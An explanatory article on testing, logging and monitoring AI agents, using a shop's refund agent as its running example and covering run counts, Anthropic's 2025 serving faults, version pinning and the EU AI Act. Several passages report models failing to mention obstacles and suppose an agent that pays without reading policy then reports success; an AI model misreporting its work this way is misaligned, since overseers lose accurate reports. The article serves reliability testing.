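The developer has to choose the number of runs and the number of permitted failures before testing. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a 299-run test that permits no failures. If the developer runs the test ten times, each time after a small prompt change that doesn't affect the failure rate, the chance of at least one pass is about 40 per cent.

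The runs also have to be independent, so they should not share a sampling seed. If the model and tools are fully deterministic, the variation between runs has to come from different requests.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate how many times a developer must run the old and new versions of an agent on a 500-problem coding benchmark to show that the new one is better. With the typical spread they found between runs, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 2 runs per version, 2 points takes 9, and 1 point takes 36. These figures assume a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain.

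Thirty-six runs of the 500 problems make 18,000 attempts. At the study's average of about 426,000 tokens per attempt, each version would need 7.7 billion tokens, so many developers will be unable to tell whether a one-point difference is real. The calculation also covers only chance differences between runs on those 500 problems, so a version that scores higher on them may still do worse on the developer's own work.

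### Check the actions and the final state

A good test of the refund agent compares the shop's database before and after each run. The agent passes if it refunded 40 dollars once, to the right card, and changed nothing else. The record of tool calls shows things the database doesn't, such as whether the agent read the returns policy before it issued the refund.

Coding benchmarks follow the same principle and accept any edit that passes the automated tests. The closing messages in Yagubyan's office tasks suggest that a test requiring identical wording would fail almost every run. It could also pass a bad run, such as one where the agent paid the wrong amount and then sent the usual email.

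Wording matters when it states a fact. If the agent's email promises 40 dollars, the test should compare that amount with the payment record. Princeton found that incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common safety violation among the agents it tracks, so it is sensible to test amounts first.

### One task says little about the next

If the shop runs the cracked-lamp request 299 times without a failure, it has ruled out a 1 per cent failure rate for that request only. A random sample of 299 real requests would support a claim about the shop's traffic as a whole, but not about each kind of request. If 1 per cent of customers want a refund split between two cards, the sample will contain about three of them. Three runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 63 per cent on the failure rate for split refunds. To get the same assurance about split refunds, the shop would need to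 test 299 of those requests.

Results from very different tasks are an even poorer guide to an agent's reliability. According to Princeton researchers, an agent that is reliable on open-ended questions may struggle with structured customer service, and the reverse also happens.

Small changes to a familiar task can also lower an agent's accuracy. The agent with the highest overall reliability on Princeton's tracker kept all of its accuracy when tools failed, but only 84 per cent of it when the instructions were reworded. Across the 15 agents, the share of accuracy kept after rewording ranged from 76 to 96 per cent. Princeton therefore recommends tests that generate variations automatically by renaming data fields, reordering tool replies or injecting faults.

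Princeton also recommends minimum scores for consistency and safety before release, with higher minimums for agents that act alone. A coding assistant that succeeds 90 per cent of the time can be useful if a programmer reviews its work. The same rate with unpredictable failures would be unacceptable for an agent that pays refunds without review. A minimum score needs a minimum number of runs, because an agent could pass a 30-run test by chance.

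### What to record

When a test fails or a customer complains, the developer has to reconstruct what the agent read and did. The record should contain the following:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version, and the model that wrote each reply | A filter may have passed the request to another model |
| Temperature, seed, reasoning effort and length limit | They affect the probabilities, the draws or where a reply stops |
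| The exact text sent at every step | Instructions, tool descriptions and the date are all part of the input |
| Every tool reply, with its time | Prices, stock and search results change |
| Screenshots and the state of the application behind them | Two identical screens can hide different data |
| Serving program, number format, and type and number of GPUs | They affect rounding |

The developer has to save the text the software sends to the model at each step, because the conversation alone isn't enough to recover it. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the software only added to the agent's history. But many deployed agents shorten or summarise a long history before the next query, so the model may no longer see the customer's original message.

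Customers of a hosted service usually can't record the information in the last row of the table. At best they get a code such as OpenAI's fingerprint, which doesn't identify what changed.

Full records also contain names, addresses and complaints. The shop can limit the privacy risk by restricting access and deleting old records, but this makes some faults harder to investigate.

### Replaying a log is different from running the agent again

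Software replays a log by stepping through the saved model and tool replies in order. It doesn't query the model, so the sequence is the same every time. An auditor can see why a customer received a refund, and a developer can check whether a new payment limit would have blocked that refund. However, a replay can't show what the agent would do if the same customer wrote again.

To find out whether an agent will repeat a logged run, the developer has to query the model again. The new run may soon depart from the old one. If the original agent looked up order 1041 and the new one searches by email address instead, the log contains no reply to that search. The developer then needs a working copy of the order system, restored to its earlier state. Returning the logged reply for order 1041 would test the agent in a situation that could never occur.

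A third method is to restart from one recorded step. The developer sends the model the saved text from just before the decision 100 times and counts the results. If the model chooses a refund 70 times and a refusal 30 times, the original refusal was a fairly common outcome. If it chooses a refund all 100 times, the refusal was rare, or something outside the saved text has changed. This method measures one decision at a time and doesn't require running any tools, as long as the developer stops each run before the chosen action takes effect.

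### Three faults under unchanged model names

In August and September 2025, several Claude models gave worse answers although Anthropic had not replaced them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, initially about 0.8 per cent, went to servers configured for much longer prompts. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the number of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

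The routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. One agent could therefore get degraded answers for most of a run while another worked normally. The rate of misrouting also varied with where a developer bought the model. On Amazon's cloud service, it peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

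The third fault went back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, different parts of the calculation could produce different most probable tokens. Engineers added a workaround.

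In late August 2025 Anthropic corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before the method and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

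Dropping the most probable token is a much worse error than rounding that changes the choice between two almost equally probable tokens. If the refund agent gave "refund" a probability of 95 per cent and the software dropped that token, the agent would have to choose between two actions with a combined probability of only 5 per cent.

The repair also changed how the service selects tokens. Anthropic switched to an exact method and warned that a few users might need to adjust top-p, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens.

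### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and trial releases to small groups did not reveal the problem. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, the evaluations were noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy controls also limited the engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong.

The first fault shows how hard it is to detect a small problem from an average score. If each benchmark question took one request and every misrouted request failed, the initial misrouting rate would lower the score by only 0.8 points. Detecting even a one-point difference on the coding benchmark takes 36 runs. A customer who sent 100 independent test requests would have had a 45 per cent chance of never reaching one of the wrong servers. For a 95 per cent chance of reaching one, the customer would have needed to send 373 requests, and more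 with sticky routing.

Since then, Anthropic has developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters. This test can work with very little data because a single Thai word in an English refund email is good evidence of a fault, whereas a slightly lower success rate might be due to chance.

### New instructions, new tools and new software around the model

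Instructions can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. In two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added to the coding agent Codex substantially reduced these omissions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the system card's finding that the new models otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

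A developer who uses one of these models outside Codex shouldn't assume that it will report obstacles as often as it does there. A test that checks only the final state can also miss unreported obstacles. If the refund agent can't open the returns policy, pays anyway and reports that everything went well, the database may still look correct. To catch this, the shop has to remove the policy file in some tests and check whether the agent reports that it's missing.

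The rest of the software around a model can matter even more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a benchmark with the test organisers' software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's. A developer who changes this software should therefore repeat the release tests, even if the model stays the same.

Updated tools need the same treatment. A tool's description is part of the prompt, so rewording it changes the model's input even if the tool works as before. The shop can store its prompts, tool descriptions and test results under one version number, which makes it easier to find the change that came before a new failure.

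Old instructions can have new effects when the model changes. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guide describes the model as more concise by default and suggests reconsidering prompts that ask it to be concise. If the shop kept such a prompt, its emails might become too short to include the refund date. The guide also notes a change in how the API treats edited history, which could affect agents that rewrite their own past messages. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* also advises developers to revisit their prompts and instruction files, so that they don't fill the context with unnecessary text.

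### What a pinned version protects

A pinned version is a model name that always refers to the same release, while an alias can switch to a newer release even if the developer doesn't change their code.

In 2025 the three largest American providers all offered some form of pinning. OpenAI sold dated snapshots alongside its aliases. Anthropic described its dated versions as fixed and promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Google described its stable versions as usually unchanging and promised two weeks' notice before switching its "latest" aliases to a new version. These terms may have changed since.

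Pinning protects against an unexpected change of model, but Anthropic's three faults all affected existing models under their usual names. Providers can also update the filters around a pinned model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards.

A pinned version also lasts only until the provider retires it. The shop should use the notice period to run the old and new versions on the same saved requests and examine every request they handle differently, because similar average scores could hide a group of customers who used to receive refunds and no longer do. A developer who runs an open-weight model can keep the weights and serving software as long as compatible hardware is available, but has to handle security updates and repairs.

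### Watching the agent after release

Princeton recommends repeating the tests at regular intervals to detect silent degradation. Lee and Park mention a monitor by Leshin and colleagues that compares the distribution of a hosted model's outputs over time. This method suits a model whose replies normally vary, because a single different reply is little evidence of a change, but a shift in the proportions of replies may indicate one.

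The shop could build a simple version by sending the same mix of test requests every day to a copy of its order system. Suppose the agent normally handles 95 per cent of them correctly. The shop would need about 430 runs before a change and 430 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop to 90 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At 50 runs a day, the runs after the change would take about nine days, during which real customers would be affected too.

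Testing for a change every day with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The shop could use a stricter threshold for the daily comparison and repeat the test with more runs whenever the result looks suspicious. Even a single payment of the wrong amount should trigger a review at once.

Customers can notice faults that the tests miss. Users' complaints prompted Anthropic's investigation, although the company at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A complaint is more useful if the shop can link it to the record of the run it concerns and to recent changes in the service.

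### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and to remain consistent in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the systems' accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems.

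The article doesn't require identical replies or set a number of test runs. An agent could word its answers differently each time and still comply. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.

An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so a shop that let its agent decide who may buy on credit could come under these rules.

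The Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers can find the dates that apply to them in the Act's current consolidated text.
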